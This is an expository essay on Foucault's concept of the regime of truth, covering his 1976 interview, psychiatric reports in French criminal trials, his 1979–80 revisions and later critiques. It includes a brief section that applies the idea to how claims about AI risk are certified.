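# Regimes of Truth, the Political Economy of Truth and the Specific Intellectual

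## Foucault's 1976 interview and the problem it addressed

The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) used the term "regime of truth" for the set of rules, procedures, institutions and speakers by which a society separates true statements from false ones and attaches effects to the true ones. He set out the idea in 1976, in the same few pages where he contrasted the universal intellectual, who speaks for everyone in the name of justice or reason, with the specific intellectual, an expert who enters politics from a particular post and with a particular body of knowledge. Both ideas deal with the common problem that most people have to act on claims they cannot check, and so need some way of knowing which to accept. Claims about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are a recent and fairly clear-cut example.

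Foucault made his name with histories of the confinement of the mad (*Madness and Civilisation*, 1961), hospital medicine (*The Birth of the Clinic*, 1963) and the prison (*Discipline and Punish*, 1975). In each book he asked how a body of expert knowledge grew up inside an institution that also held power over the people it studied. The Collège de France in Paris elected him in 1969, and he was its Professor of the History of Systems of Thought until his death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003).

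In the 1976 interview *Truth and Power*, Foucault explained his choice of subjects. When he was a student in the early 1950s, French intellectuals were arguing about the political status of science. The background was the case of Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist whose false theory of heredity had become official doctrine under Stalin. Foucault thought physics or organic chemistry was the wrong place to start, because the links between those sciences and the economic and political order are too complicated to trace. He thought they were easier to trace in psychiatry, because its scientific standing was low and its practice depended openly on institutions, economic needs and the regulation of social life.

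The French intellectual left said nothing about this work until about 1968. Foucault said this was partly because Marxist academics wanted recognition from the universities and so preferred prestigious topics such as mathematics and physics, and partly because their tradition had no approved terms for the political role of medicine. He also suspected that people close to the French Communist Party preferred not to discuss confinement when many of them sensed that the Soviet camps existed.

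### The last question

Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino, two Italian friends of Foucault's, interviewed him in June 1976 about Marxism, war, sexuality and the state. They ended by asking what use his work could have in everyday political struggles, and what position was left for an intellectual who is neither the spokesman of a large organisation nor a "master of truth". A party spokesman draws authority from the party, which is supposed to represent the interests of a class. The master of truth claims to see what is just and true for everybody. Without either role, it is not obvious why anyone should listen to an intellectual.

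This was a pressing problem in Paris, where the left was quarrelling over the Communist Party, according to Edgardo Castro's introduction to *Microfísica del poder* (2019), an Argentine edition of Foucault's texts. The Socialists had formed an electoral alliance with the Communists in 1972, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* came out in Paris in 1973, and Maoist groups were rejecting political representation altogether. Foucault had discussed a related question with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze in 1972. In that conversation, *Intellectuals and Power*, Deleuze told him that the theorist no longer represented anyone, and that people in struggle no longer accepted a party or union as their conscience.

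The question was also personal for Foucault. Peter Levine points out in *Foucault the engaged scholar* that Foucault was himself a world-famous philosopher who filled lecture halls, a role close to the one he said was finished. In 1980 he agreed to an interview with the newspaper *Le Monde* only if it withheld his name.

Foucault answered the last question in writing, and his answer reads like a short essay. It contains the best-known statement of the regime of truth and also describes the two kinds of intellectual. He discusses them together because he thinks an expert's local fight gains wider meaning from its connection to the way a whole society sorts true from false. He offered this as a hypothesis, not a finished theory, admitted that it must seem confused, and closed with a few propositions that he described as suggestions for further testing.

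The way the text reached print may have encouraged that. Colin Gordon, Foucault's English translator and editor, gives the sequence in his *Bibliography*. The French weekly *Politique-Hebdo* published an excerpt on 29 November 1976, before the full interview had appeared anywhere. The British journal *Radical Philosophy* printed Gordon's translation of the excerpt in summer 1977 as *The political function of the intellectual* (1977), with a headnote describing it as extracts from a "preface" to a forthcoming Italian collection. That collection, *Microfisica del potere* ("microphysics of power"), came out in Turin in 1977 and opened with the full interview. The French journal *L'Arc* published a version the same year that Gordon calls "shortened and scrambled"; Castro adds that it dropped some questions and merged some answers.

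A Sydney volume of 1979 then gave English readers the interview without the passage on intellectuals, which they already had. The whole interview appeared in English as the sixth chapter of Foucault's *Power/Knowledge* (1980), which Gordon edited. (Gordon later recalled that Foucault had asked him to consult Pasquino about putting the book together.) So for about three years the passage on intellectuals circulated in English without the long discussion of power and ideology that leads up to it.

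### Statement, discourse, power

That discussion supplies three terms without which the last answer is hard to follow.

A statement (*énoncé*) is something said, considered together with who says it, from what position and under what rules. Deleuze, in a lecture from his *Seminar on Foucault, 1985-1986* (2022), warned against confusing it with a word, a sentence or a proposition, and found it curious that Foucault gave so few examples. One of them, in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969), is the row of letters A, Z, E, R, T, which is not a statement on the keys of a French typewriter but is one in a typing manual that shows how French keyboards are arranged. To take a medical example, "He is a danger to himself" is one sentence, but Foucault would see two statements when a worried neighbour says it and when a psychiatrist writes it on an admission form, and only the psychiatrist's can help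 to put the man in hospital.

A discourse is a body of such statements with rules of its own. Gordon, introducing a later collection, Foucault's *Power*, explains that the rules govern what people may say on a subject, who may say it, in what setting and with what effect. Foucault's example in the interview is medicine. Towards the end of the eighteenth century, within some twenty-five or thirty years, doctors' opinions changed, and so did the way they looked at patients, the way they talked about them and the practices that supported their knowledge. *The Birth of the Clinic* sums up the shift in the doctor's opening question, which changed from "What is the matter with you?" to "Where does it hurt?" Foucault argues that new discoveries do not account for this shift, which was a change in the rules that determine which statements are fit for scientific testing. He was already using the word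 "regime" for those rules some way before the interview's last answer.

Power is the term readers most often misunderstand, because in everyday speech power mainly stops people from doing things. Foucault thought this view far too narrow, and admitted that he had relied on it himself in *Madness and Civilisation*, where he imagined a lively, talkative madness that psychiatry then silenced. He asked why anyone would obey power if it only prohibited things. It lasts because it also produces habits, skills, pleasures and knowledge, among other things.

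The growth of population statistics illustrates what he meant. In the eighteenth century, European administrators came to think they could not govern a state without knowing its people, so they began to collect birth and death rates. This was part of a wider effort to manage health, housing and fertility. The demography that came out of it is real knowledge, and it also gave governments something new to act on, since they could not set out to lower a death rate until someone had calculated it. Foucault added that relations of this kind extend well beyond the state, through families, schools and hospitals, and that the state depends on them.

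### Why "truth and power"

Marxists of the period typically discussed knowledge and politics by contrasting science, which they regarded as true, with ideology, a distorted picture that served the ruling class. Near the end of his written answer, Foucault proposed dropping this distinction and thinking about the problems of intellectuals in terms of "truth" and "power".

Earlier in the interview, Foucault had given three reasons for finding the concept of ideology difficult to use. First, calling something ideology contrasts it with something else that already counts as truth, and he wanted to study how things come to count as truth. Second, the concept assumes a subject whose mind ideology can mislead, whereas he was trying to explain how history forms such subjects. Third, Marxist theory treats ideology as secondary, a reflection of underlying economic forces, which leaves knowledge with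 little influence of its own.

The inquiry therefore covers sound knowledge as well as bad. As Gordon notes, Foucault was interested in knowledge that served power because it worked, not because it was false. A hospital exercises as much power over patients when it confines them on an accurate diagnosis as when it confines them on a mistaken one. In the first case, exposing errors will not reveal how the hospital operates.

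A common objection is that Foucault's account reduces truth to whatever the powerful accept. Parts of the interview can be read this way, since Foucault wrote that truth "is already power" and spoke of discourses that are in themselves neither true nor false. Gordon rejects the objection, citing Foucault's remark that psychiatry's part in the exercise of power does not cast doubt on its scientific validity or its success as treatment. He also cites a comparison with physics, in which a physicist who learned that the science had begun in a sordid episode might be intrigued but would not think the equations any less sound.

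Gordon has the stronger argument, at least for the 1976 text. Foucault said there that the rules of a science make its propositions capable of being verified or falsified, which would be odd if he thought that nothing was ever true or false. The puzzling phrase makes sense if it applies to a discourse as a whole. A set of rules for diagnosis, for example, is not true or false in the way that a particular diagnosis is. The approach can show how a claim came to be accepted and what followed, but finding out whether the claim is correct still requires looking at the evidence for it.

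### AI risk claims

Foucault had no view on the dangers of AI. The written answer mentions the "computer expert" once, in a list with the nuclear scientist and the pharmacologist. He is not responsible for analyses that apply his terms to AI. But his reason for starting with psychiatry is also a reason to study the measurement of AI risk. It is a young practice with unsettled methods and close ties to companies and governments that have a large stake in the results.

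An AI risk claim is a statement about harm that AI systems could do, or about what could prevent it. Some claims describe a model's present ability, for example that it can find an unknown flaw in a common operating system and write a working attack without human help. Others predict an event, such as AI causing a disaster that kills millions of people before 2040. Others are about safeguards, for example that the filters around a model will stop a determined user from getting instructions for making a dangerous virus.

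Many of these claims come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs base them largely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might have a model try to break into a hundred computer systems and count how often it succeeds. Outside firms and research groups also run evaluations. So do safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

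Outsiders can check some of this work. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with enough computing power can run a public test on the model and compare results. But outsiders usually can't check the claims that matter most for safety. The lab may not have released the model, or may let the public use it only with its safeguards on, so nobody outside can see what it would do without them. Testers also often keep their questions secret, because a published question can end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test, and a good question about biological weapons may itself be dangerous to publish. Even a tester with full access can misread a failure, since the model may lack the ability or may just have had poor instructions.

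One successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard such as a filter works, but even a thousand failed attacks cannot prove it. The company usually holds the records of what real users have tried. Forecasts pose a more basic problem because the event has not happened yet. A forecaster's past record on elections or oil prices is some evidence, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no earlier cases on which to score forecasts.

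A lab has to decide whether to release a model, and a government whether to regulate it, before any of this is clear. So people rely on claims that someone else has certified. From here on, certifying a statement means giving it the standing that lets others act on it without checking it themselves. A certified statement may be inaccurate. If a minister puts off a new rule because a safety institute found a model's safeguards adequate, the minister has acted on a certified claim, even if the safeguards fail the following week.

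## The parts of a regime of truth

Foucault fitted his definition into a single sentence of the written answer. Each society has its regime of truth, Foucault wrote, and he listed what belongs to one without explaining any item on the list. In plainer words, it has five parts:

1. The types of discourse that a society accepts and treats as true. These settle which statements people will consider at all. An astrologer's forecast has no chance in a modern court, however well it fits the facts, because it is the wrong kind of statement.
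2. The mechanisms and "instances" that allow people to tell true statements from false ones. (In French an *instance* can be a body with authority to decide, such as a tribunal.) They work on statements that someone has already made, and they usually leave a trace, such as a ruling or a failed test.
3. The way a society sanctions true and false statements. To sanction can mean to approve or to penalise, and both senses fit here. The thing to look for is what happens next, both to the statement and to the person who made it.
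4. The techniques and procedures that a society values for getting at the truth, such as the experiment or the confession. They are easiest to spot when people distrust a claim only because of the method behind it.
5. The status of the people whose job is to say what counts as true. If the same words carry weight from one speaker and none from another, status probably explains the difference.

Techniques and mechanisms are easy to confuse. A blood test is a technique for finding something out, while a laboratory's rule for rejecting contaminated samples is a mechanism for sorting good results from bad. The list is closer to a checklist than a theory, since Foucault did not say how the parts fit together or which matters most. He revised the idea in 1979 and 1980.

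### The psychiatrist in court

Before he wrote the list, Foucault had studied a good test case for it, the psychiatric report on a defendant in a French criminal trial. In his summary of his teaching for 1974–75, which the Collège de France (2024) has put online, he traces the practice to the early nineteenth century and the cases of Cornier, Léger and Papavoine, three killers whose acts seemed monstrous to their contemporaries.

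The law of the time gave psychiatrists a narrow task. Under article 64 of the penal code of 1810, there was no crime if the accused was of unsound mind at the time of the act. A court could therefore find a defendant guilty or mad, but not both. Foucault recounts in the first chapter of *Discipline and Punish* that the lower courts soon ignored this. Despite several rulings from the supreme court of appeal, they treated some defendants as both guilty and mad, and as less guilty the madder they were. A reform of 1832 then allowed juries to find attenuating circumstances, so a court could adjust the sentence to the supposed degree of illness.

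From 1958 the psychiatrist had to say whether the person was a danger to society, whether he was susceptible to punishment, and whether he could be cured or readjusted. None of these questions concerns the person's state of mind when he committed the act. Foucault concluded that the psychiatrist had stopped being an expert on responsibility and become "an adviser on punishment".

On 8 January 1975 Foucault opened the course published as *Les anormaux* (2012; *Abnormal* in English) by reading some of these reports aloud. One, from 1955, concerned Denise Labbé, who had killed her small daughter, and her lover, Jacques Algarron, who was accused of inciting her. The experts wrote that they could not take sides on his guilt, but then reasoned at length on the assumption that he had influenced her. They dwelt on his illegitimate birth, his pride and his mistresses. They diagnosed "Bovarysm", after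 Flaubert's heroine, "Don Juanism", and "erostratism", after the man who burned down the temple at Ephesus. They concluded that he had no mental illness and was fully responsible, and admitted that this conclusion would have been enough on its own. In another report, on men accused of blackmail, the expert called one of them "particularly repugnant".

The lecture hall laughed. Foucault remarked that few discourses can decide whether a man goes free, count as truth and also make people laugh. (France still had the death penalty, so he could add that some of them had the power to kill.)

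The court accepted these reports as scientific discourse because qualified people in a scientific institution wrote them, and only such people could. It did not accept them for their content, which according to Foucault broke even the most elementary rules for forming a scientific discourse, as well as the rules of law.

The official mechanism for telling true from false was *intime conviction*, the inner conviction of the judge or juror. In 1791 it replaced the system of legal proof, under which custom fixed the value of each kind of evidence and judges added the values up. A defendant could receive three-quarters of a punishment on three-quarters of a proof. Voltaire and the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria ridiculed this arithmetic. Under the new principle, a court could convict only if it was certain. It could consider any evidence, whether or not the law had approved that kind in advance,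 and had to weigh it as any thinking person would. Foucault called both systems "regimes" in this lecture, seventeen months before the interview.

Foucault argued that practice never matched the principle. Jurors with doubts often convicted anyway and then found attenuating circumstances, so weak evidence still led to a reduced sentence, much as half a proof once had. He cited the recent trial of Pierre Goldman, in which a Paris jury gave Goldman the life sentence that the prosecutor had requested in December 1974. The prosecutor was astonished, and Foucault explained that the prosecutor was used to juries giving a sentence one step lower than requested whenever they had some doubt.

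The speaker's status also distorted the principle. A police report had an advantage over other testimony because a sworn officer had made it, and an expert report had one because its author was an expert. Foucault described such statements as presumed true because of the speaker's position, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. This partly disables the official mechanism, since a juror who is supposed to weigh the reasons may well defer to the author's status instead.

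The experts relied on two techniques, the personal examination and the life history. Foucault thought these turned an act into a trait. An examiner takes the crime, finds "psychological immaturity" or a "poorly structured personality" behind it, and presents the trait as the cause, although its description largely repeats the crime in general terms. No law forbids emotional imbalance, but Foucault argued that in practice the court punished it along with the offence, because the report had supplied a psychological and moral double of the offence.

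The sanction for an accepted report was mostly its effect on the defendant, who might go to a hospital instead of a prison, or stay confined for longer. Foucault said much less about what happened to experts who got it wrong. The Algarron experts expected people to accuse them of intruding on the jury's role or of saying too little, but they didn't list being mistaken among the likely criticisms. This suggests that the courts policed the expert's role more closely than his accuracy, though one report is weak evidence for that.

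The whole case has a similar weakness, because Foucault picked texts that would strike an audience, from a short series written between 1955 and 1974. We cannot tell from them how good the average report was or how often juries followed one, though he did insist that the blackmail report was routine. He also worked from what experts and legislators wrote, so the views of defendants and patients rarely appear. According to *Dangerousness and the Dangerous Individual in French Historiography*, French historians have been correcting this since the late 2000s by studying the patient's point of view and the conflicts and rival discourses to which Foucault had paid little attention.

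### The circular relation

In the propositions that close the interview, Foucault described truth and power as forming a circle, in which systems of power produce and sustain truth, and truth has effects of power that extend it in turn. The courtroom example illustrates both parts of this circle.

The state gives psychiatrists standing in its courts, access to defendants and a set of questions to answer. A psychiatrist can then examine people who would never have come to a private practice and produce a finding, for example that a man is dangerous but treatable. Based on this finding, the court orders confinement with treatment. Someone then has to decide whether the treatment has worked, so the sentence creates work for more assessors, including prison psychologists, educators and the magistrates who supervise sentences. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault called such people subsidiary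 judges because the length and form of a punishment had come to depend partly on them.

These assessors need files and categories, and they improve both with material from the people in their charge. When officials next revise the rules, the profession already has posts, records and a vocabulary, and is ready to answer more questions than before. The code of 1810 raised one question about a defendant's mind at one moment in the past. By 1958 there were three questions, about what sort of person he was and what he might do in future.

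By this point, psychiatrists know more about offenders, and punishment covers more of the offender's life. Foucault thought neither change could have happened without the other, and he proposed giving up the traditional belief that knowledge develops only where power relations are suspended. In his view, the prison and the court helped create what the experts studied, because "the offender", as a type of person with a history and a prognosis, existed only once institutions were observing people and writing reports on them.

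This circle doesn't require bad faith, since the legislators may want humane sentences and the psychiatrists may be careful. It also doesn't show that the findings are wrong, but it can weaken one of the checks on them, although Foucault did not make this point himself. If experts call a harmless man dangerous, he is confined and has little chance to show that he would have hurt nobody. But when a man they called harmless kills someone, the mistake becomes public. Courts therefore hear about the second kind of mistake far more often than the first, and a cautious expert can be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

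### Being true and being accepted as true

Much of the dispute about Foucault's idea comes from his use of the word "truth". He warned in the interview that he meant the rules for sorting true from false, not the truths that people are to discover and accept. So when he wrote of a battle around truth, he meant a fight over those rules and over truth's role in politics and the economy.

Whether a statement is true and whether it is accepted as true are separate questions. "Algarron has no mental illness" is true if he had none, and it is accepted as true if the court relied on it. The experts may well have been right about him even though their reasoning was absurd, in which case the court accepted a true statement for poor reasons. If a fellow soldier had told the police the same thing, he would have been just as right, but his opinion would have carried no weight as a diagnosis. A psychiatrist's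 diagnosis can decide a defendant's sentence even when it is mistaken.

Regimes differ in how closely acceptance follows truth. People accept a well-run laboratory's result largely because such laboratories have a good record, so its acceptance is some evidence that it is true. The link looks much looser in the expert reports that Foucault read out. The five parts help explain how a statement gained acceptance, but measuring how often such statements are right requires other work, such as following up people whom courts released after experts had declared them dangerous.

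The 1975 lecture depends on this difference between status and quality. In it, Foucault proposed "grotesque" as a precise term for a person or discourse whose status gives them effects of power that their quality should rule out. He applied the term to Nero and Mussolini, to the shabby official in a large bureaucracy, and to the expert reports.

In *Truth*, an entry in the *Cambridge Foucault Lexicon*, Deere likewise finds no claim in Foucault's work on madness that psychiatric discourse is false. But Deere also attributes to him the more unsettling idea that a regime of truth helps to produce the objects its statements are about. Nobody could have been recorded as having a "poorly structured personality" before that category existed. For statements of this kind, the rules not only sort what people say but also partly determine what would make a statement true. Even after examiners have agreed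 what the category means, they can still apply it to someone it doesn't fit.

### Foucault's closing proposals

Foucault ended the interview by suggesting what an intellectual should try to change. He rejected the aim of freeing truth from all power as a "chimera", because he argued that truth is already power. Applied to a courtroom, this is a fairly modest claim. An expert opinion that could not influence anything would be useless to a court, and any procedure for checking opinions gives authority to whoever runs it. Abolishing the psychiatrist's role would leave the judge or the police officer to decide whether a defendant was ill.

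What Foucault proposed instead was to detach the power of truth from the forms of "hegemony" within which it currently operates. Hegemony is a Marxist term for the dominance of a group that others largely accept as normal. He thought the social, economic and cultural forms of it all mattered. He added that correcting people's beliefs would not be enough, because the problem lay in the political, economic and institutional regime that produces truth. Nor did he expect a change of economic system to solve it by itself. The same regime had been a condition for the growth of capitalism, he wrote, and with some modifications it operated in the socialist countries too. (He left China open, since he knew little about it.)

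He gave no programme for detachment, but in the case of the psychiatric report it could mean changing how courts use experts. A court could confine the expert to the old question of the defendant's state of mind at the time of the act. It could also pay for a second expert chosen by the defence, let the defendant answer the report in his own words, and make the expert explain the reasoning to the jury. The psychiatrist's finding would still have effects under such rules, but fewer of them would come simply from the psychiatrist's status, and the people affected would have more chance to contest it.

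Each of these examples looks like an improvement to someone who already believes that defendants deserve a hearing and that reasons should count for more than rank. But Foucault did not argue for either belief, and critics soon objected to this.

### The objection that truth becomes power

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Foucault on freedom and truth*, first published in 1984, that Foucault's position was incoherent. He read Foucault as holding that each regime makes its own truth. On that view, a society that replaces one regime with another gets no closer to the truth, and a historian who exposes a regime is only speaking from inside a different one. Yet Foucault's histories read like exposures, and exposing something means showing what a disguise conceals, which requires a notion of truth. Calling something power also implies that it imposes on people, which requires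 some idea of how they would be freer without it.

The charge has a basis in the text. Foucault remarked that truth is already power, and he proposed that truth "is to be understood as a system of ordered procedures" for producing and circulating statements. If this defines what makes a statement true, then any statement the procedures accept is true, and they cannot be mistaken. The definition would also apply to Foucault's own books, so his account of the prison would be true only insofar as some regime had accepted it.

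Foucault denied the charge that he equated power with knowledge. *The architectonic of Foucault's critique* (Lorenzini and Tiisala, 2023) quotes against it a later interview in which he said of the two, "If they were identical, I would not have to study them". This settles what he meant to claim, but the argument is weaker than it looks, because someone can study how two things are related and discover that they are identical. Chemists, for example, had to study how water was related to hydrogen and oxygen before they could say what water was.

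Lorenzini and Tiisala's better argument starts from a 1978 lecture in which Foucault said that critique questions truth about its effects of power, and power about its discourses of truth. A defendant does the first when he accepts his diagnosis but disputes what the court may do to him because of it. The second is clearest in Foucault's late work on *parrhesia*, a Greek word for telling the truth at some risk to oneself. Suppose a prison psychiatrist announces that her colleagues are confining healthy people, and the ministry, the courts and the profession all reject what she says. If truth were whatever the powerful accept, her statement would be false when she made it, and her courage would have no purpose. Foucault could not have described such a person as telling the truth if he had thought that truth was only what the powerful accept.

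This is a convincing reading of Foucault's work as a whole, but it is less direct as evidence of his thinking in 1976. The lectures on *parrhesia* came years later, and they show what he came to need more than what he had already worked out.

Lorenzini (2023), in *The Force of Truth*, draws a distinction that the interview lacks, between truth and the force of truth. On this account, Foucault questioned how some truth claims gain the power to govern people's conduct while others do not, but never questioned truth itself. For example, "This man is dangerous" may be true, but the further conclusion that he should stay in confinement after his sentence ends depends on laws and institutions that could be different. The terms are Lorenzini's, but they fit Foucault's warning about the word "truth". They also make sense of his proposal to detach truth's power from hegemony, which would be pointless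 if truth and its force were the same thing.

The reductionist charge therefore fails on the most plausible reading of the interview, though Foucault's wording invited it. Another part of Taylor's objection does not depend on reduction. Taylor observed that Foucault's histories seem to criticise what they describe, and so imply some good that people have repressed or failed to achieve. Foucault did not say what that good was. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, notes that related complaints of "crypto-normativity" from Taylor, Nancy Fraser and Jürgen Habermas have long overshadowed Foucault's work. Crypto-normativity means relying on values without admitting or defending them.

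Freyenhagen answers that Foucault's work is aimed at domination, in which people accept existing power relations as if they were fixed and inevitable. Theory can help by showing that these relations can change. This gives Foucault a recognisable purpose and explains why he wrote histories, since a practice that began in 1832, for example, is not a law of nature. But this answer offers little help in choosing between two regimes that are equally open to change, and no help in deciding which is better at telling true statements from false ones.

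Foucault's 1975 lecture supports the critics on this point. He called the old arithmetic of proof ridiculous and the expert reports a parody of science. His audience laughed because they already had some idea of what science and justice should look like, and he relied on that idea without defending it.

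## How Foucault revised the idea in 1979 and 1980

Foucault did not defend those values, but he returned to the regime of truth in lectures at the Collège de France in January 1979 and February 1980. He made the idea more exact by separating the question of how people settle whether a statement is true from the question of why they then feel obliged to act on it. The 1976 definition had combined the two.

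Lorenzini, in *What is a 'Regime of Truth'?* (2015), follows the term "regime of truth" through Foucault's work from 1975 to 1980. A later blog post, *Daniele Lorenzini on On the Government of the Living* (2016), traces its first appearance to the opening chapter of *Discipline and Punish* (1975) and discusses the new definition that Foucault gave in 1980. Foucault also used the term several times in his lecture of 17 January 1979. Weir, a sociologist, was therefore wrong to write in *The Concept of Truth Regime* (2008) that Foucault introduced it in a single interview in 1976 and then abandoned it "forever". Weir went on to fill this supposed gap with a theory of several kinds of truth.

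The slow publication of the lectures explains part of the mistake. The 1980 course came out in French only in 2012 and in English in 2014, so Weir had no published text to consult. Overlooking the 1979 course is harder to excuse, since the French edition had been out for four years when Weir wrote. Weir was right that the 1976 version stayed a sketch, because Foucault later gave new definitions instead of developing his list of five parts.

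On its page about Foucault's 1980 course, *Government of the living*, the Collège de France describes a history of "regimes of truth" running through all his lectures there. This fairly describes his interests, but he had been lecturing there for about four years before he used the term.

### From the just price to the true price

The 1979 course, published in English as *The Birth of Biopolitics* (2008), is mostly about liberalism. Foucault understood it as a way of governing that took shape around the middle of the eighteenth century, in which the state tries to limit itself. Liberal governments constantly worry about whether they are governing too much or too little, so they need a way to tell when a measure has gone wrong. Foucault argued that they found one in the market.

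From the Middle Ages until the early eighteenth century, according to Foucault, the market had been above all a place of justice, or a "site of jurisdiction". Officials regulated what sellers could bring, where it came from, how it was made, what duties they owed on it and how the sale took place. They also regulated the price, which was supposed to be just, meaning that it had to bear some relation to the work done, the merchant's needs, and what customers needed and could afford. For basic goods such as food, the rules were meant to let at least some of the poorest people buy as well as the better-off. The authorities also tried to protect buyers from bad goods and dishonest sellers.

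By the middle of the eighteenth century, writers on economics had begun to describe the market as having its own mechanisms, which officials would only damage by interfering. If officials left them alone, a price would form that reflected the relation between production cost and demand. The French economist Boisguilbert called this the "natural" price, and the physiocrats, a later school of French economists, called it the "good" price. People sometimes still spoke of a "just" price, though the phrase no longer had much to do with justice.

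The grain trade shows the difference this made. If the price of grain doubles after a poor harvest, a magistrate of the old kind judges the price by a standard of fairness. He asks whether the dealers are cheating, and may order them to sell for less. An economist of the new kind uses the price to judge the government, and asks what it has done to make grain scarce. Perhaps an earlier price limit discouraged farmers from planting, or a ban on moving grain between provinces kept it from the towns that needed it.

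Foucault's name for a market that people use in the second way is a "site of veridiction". Veridiction is speech that counts as true or false under a given set of rules for checking it, and a site of veridiction is a place or institution whose results people take to show what is true. He was careful to add that prices are not themselves true or false in the strict sense. They serve as a standard for telling which government measures are correct and which are mistaken. (Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, extend the idea by treating a price as an estimate of probability.)

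This changed what it meant to govern well. A king who capped the price of bread might have had every legal right to do so, and might have acted out of concern for the poor, but he could now be wrong anyway. Lawyers had long argued over what made a ruler legitimate and which rights he held. Foucault thought they now also had to write laws that kept the state out of areas where intervention would not work, whether or not the state had a right to intervene.

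Foucault traced the market's new role to several developments that came together in the eighteenth century, including a new influx of gold, fairly stable currencies, growth in population and farm output, and the arrival in government of technical experts with their own methods. He refused to name any single cause, and he rejected the simple explanation that economists had a good theory and persuaded ministers of it. He thought a historian should show how the connections among these developments made the change possible, and that trying to prove it was inevitable was futile.

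The lecture meets this modest standard of explanation only in outline, because Foucault names these developments without tracing how any of them changed what officials did with prices. The account also leaves out the practical difficulty of interpreting prices. Grain may be expensive because of a foolish law or a wet summer, and you can't tell which from the price alone. So when a government accepts the market as a test of its policies, it also gives standing to the people who claim to know how to interpret the results, and they can be wrong even when the prices are accurate.

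### Conditions and effects

Foucault used the market to explain what he had been doing in his earlier books. Courts and prisons had begun by judging people under rules, and at some point they also became concerned with establishing truth. Criminal courts went from asking the accused "What have you done?" to asking "Who are you?", which gave psychiatric experts much to report on. Similarly, priests and later doctors, who had long sorted sexual acts into the permitted and the forbidden, came to want the truth about a person's desires as well.

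In each case he wanted to find what he now called the regime of veridiction, the rules by which people can establish which statements in a discourse are true or false. This is narrower than his 1976 definition, which also covered the status of speakers and what happens to them. The new term also makes his 1976 warning about "truth" unnecessary, because nobody would suppose that a statement is correct merely because there are rules for checking it.

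He then said that criticism of knowledge should determine "under what conditions and with what effects a veridiction is exercised". He contrasted this with two easier kinds of criticism, one complaining that psychiatry is oppressive because it is false and the other that it is oppressive because it is true. He thought the second only slightly more sophisticated. He also dismissed the old complaint that reason itself is oppressive, saying that unreason is just as bad and that lies and errors involve as much abuse of power as truths do.

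In the grain example, the conditions include a trade free enough for prices to move, officials who record them, and a body of theory that connects prices to policy. The effects include a minister dropping a price limit and a labourer paying more for bread that month. An investigator can establish all of this without deciding whether the theory is sound.

Foucault still treated the soundness of a theory as a real question. He said that nineteenth-century doctors made many stupid claims about sex, but he thought listing them did little good. For him, the politically important matter was the regime of veridiction that had allowed the doctors to assert as true things that "we now know were perhaps not true at all". The remark is hedged, but it only makes sense if a claim can pass every accepted check and still be false. It came less than three years after the interview and is better evidence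 on this point than anything in it.

### "It is true, therefore I submit"

A year later Foucault turned to the other question, why people feel bound by what they accept as true. The 1980 course, *On the Government of the Living*, opens with the Roman emperor Septimius Severus, who held audiences under a dome painted with the stars as they had stood at his birth. The painting presented his rule as written in the heavens. (*The Christian Art of Being Governed* (Gordon, 2015) recounts a story that one part of the sky was blank, so that no visitor could work out when the emperor would die.) The painting did not help him collect taxes or run an army. Foucault concluded that rulers display truths far beyond what they need to govern effectively. He coined the word "alethurgy" for the procedures, verbal or nonverbal, by which people bring to light what they hold to be true, such as scientific proofs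 and confessions.

Lorenzini, in *Anarcheology and the Emergence of the Alethurgic Subject* (2020), attributes this to two changes in Foucault's thinking. Foucault had moved from studying power to studying government, in the broad sense of guiding how people behave, because he thought his earlier work focused too narrowly on domination. Government also relies on people guiding themselves. He now wanted to make a similar move from knowledge to truth, since organised knowledge is only one form in which truth appears.

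On 6 February he accordingly redefined the regime of truth as whatever determines individuals' obligations towards the procedures that bring truth to light. He spoke of obligations because, between accepting that something is true and acting on it, a person makes a commitment that usually goes unnoticed, of the form "it is true, therefore I submit". Foucault claimed that the truth does not supply the "therefore". As he put it in a passage that Lorenzini quotes, "It is not true that the truth constrains only by truth."

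A nurse tests positive for tuberculosis. Her doctor tells her to stay away from work, take antibiotics for six months and name the people she has recently spent time with. The test is accurate, and she does have the disease. But her obligation to do these things comes from public health law, her employer's rules and her own wish not to infect her patients, not from the bacteria in her lungs. A hundred years ago the same result would have been just as true, but the "therefore" that followed it might have been a stay in a sanatorium.

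This means she can accept the diagnosis and still ask whether six months is necessary or who will see the list of names. Telling her only that the test is reliable doesn't answer either question. None of this suggests that she should ignore the doctor. A "therefore" can be excellent, and this one protects sick people from a dangerous infection.

So far this resembles David Hume's point in 1740 that statements about what is the case do not by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Foucault added the historical question of how a particular "therefore" came to seem obvious, and to whom. He also made the stronger claim that even accepting a truth, before acting on it, involves a commitment of this sort, though in some fields people hardly notice it.

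The stronger claim is harder to defend. If someone follows a proof and sees that it works, there seems to be no further step at which she decides to submit to it. Saying "this is true, but I don't accept it" is close to self-contradiction. Foucault's example was René Descartes, who reasoned "I think, therefore I am". Foucault argued that Descartes could rely on this only if he was qualified to reason, which meant that neither he nor his society considered him mad. The example shows that societies decide whose reasoning counts, and that a psychiatric patient with a good argument may be ignored. It does not show that an argument's power to convince someone who understands it depends on social rules. A separate decision to submit is much easier to find where a truth leads to action, as it does in most political disputes about expertise.

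The rest of the 1980 course deals with early Christianity, which obliged believers not only to accept truths others had found but also to produce truths about themselves. In the first monasteries a monk had to examine his thoughts continually and report all of them to a spiritual director. Gros, in *Confess and Obey* (2014), points out that this reversed the practice of the ancient philosophical schools, where the master spoke and the disciple kept silent. Foucault ended the course by describing the practice of putting one's own truth into words as one of the basic forms of our obedience.

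Foucault did not show how obedience in a desert monastery became obedience to a modern state. Gordon, who heard one of the lectures, recalls being disappointed that Foucault seemed to change his plan. Foucault had begun by promising to explain why people accept their governments, and the material on monks was only loosely connected to that. Gordon also doubts that confession makes people easier to govern, and notes that Foucault had doubts of his own. The "therefore" is useful whether or not this history is correct.

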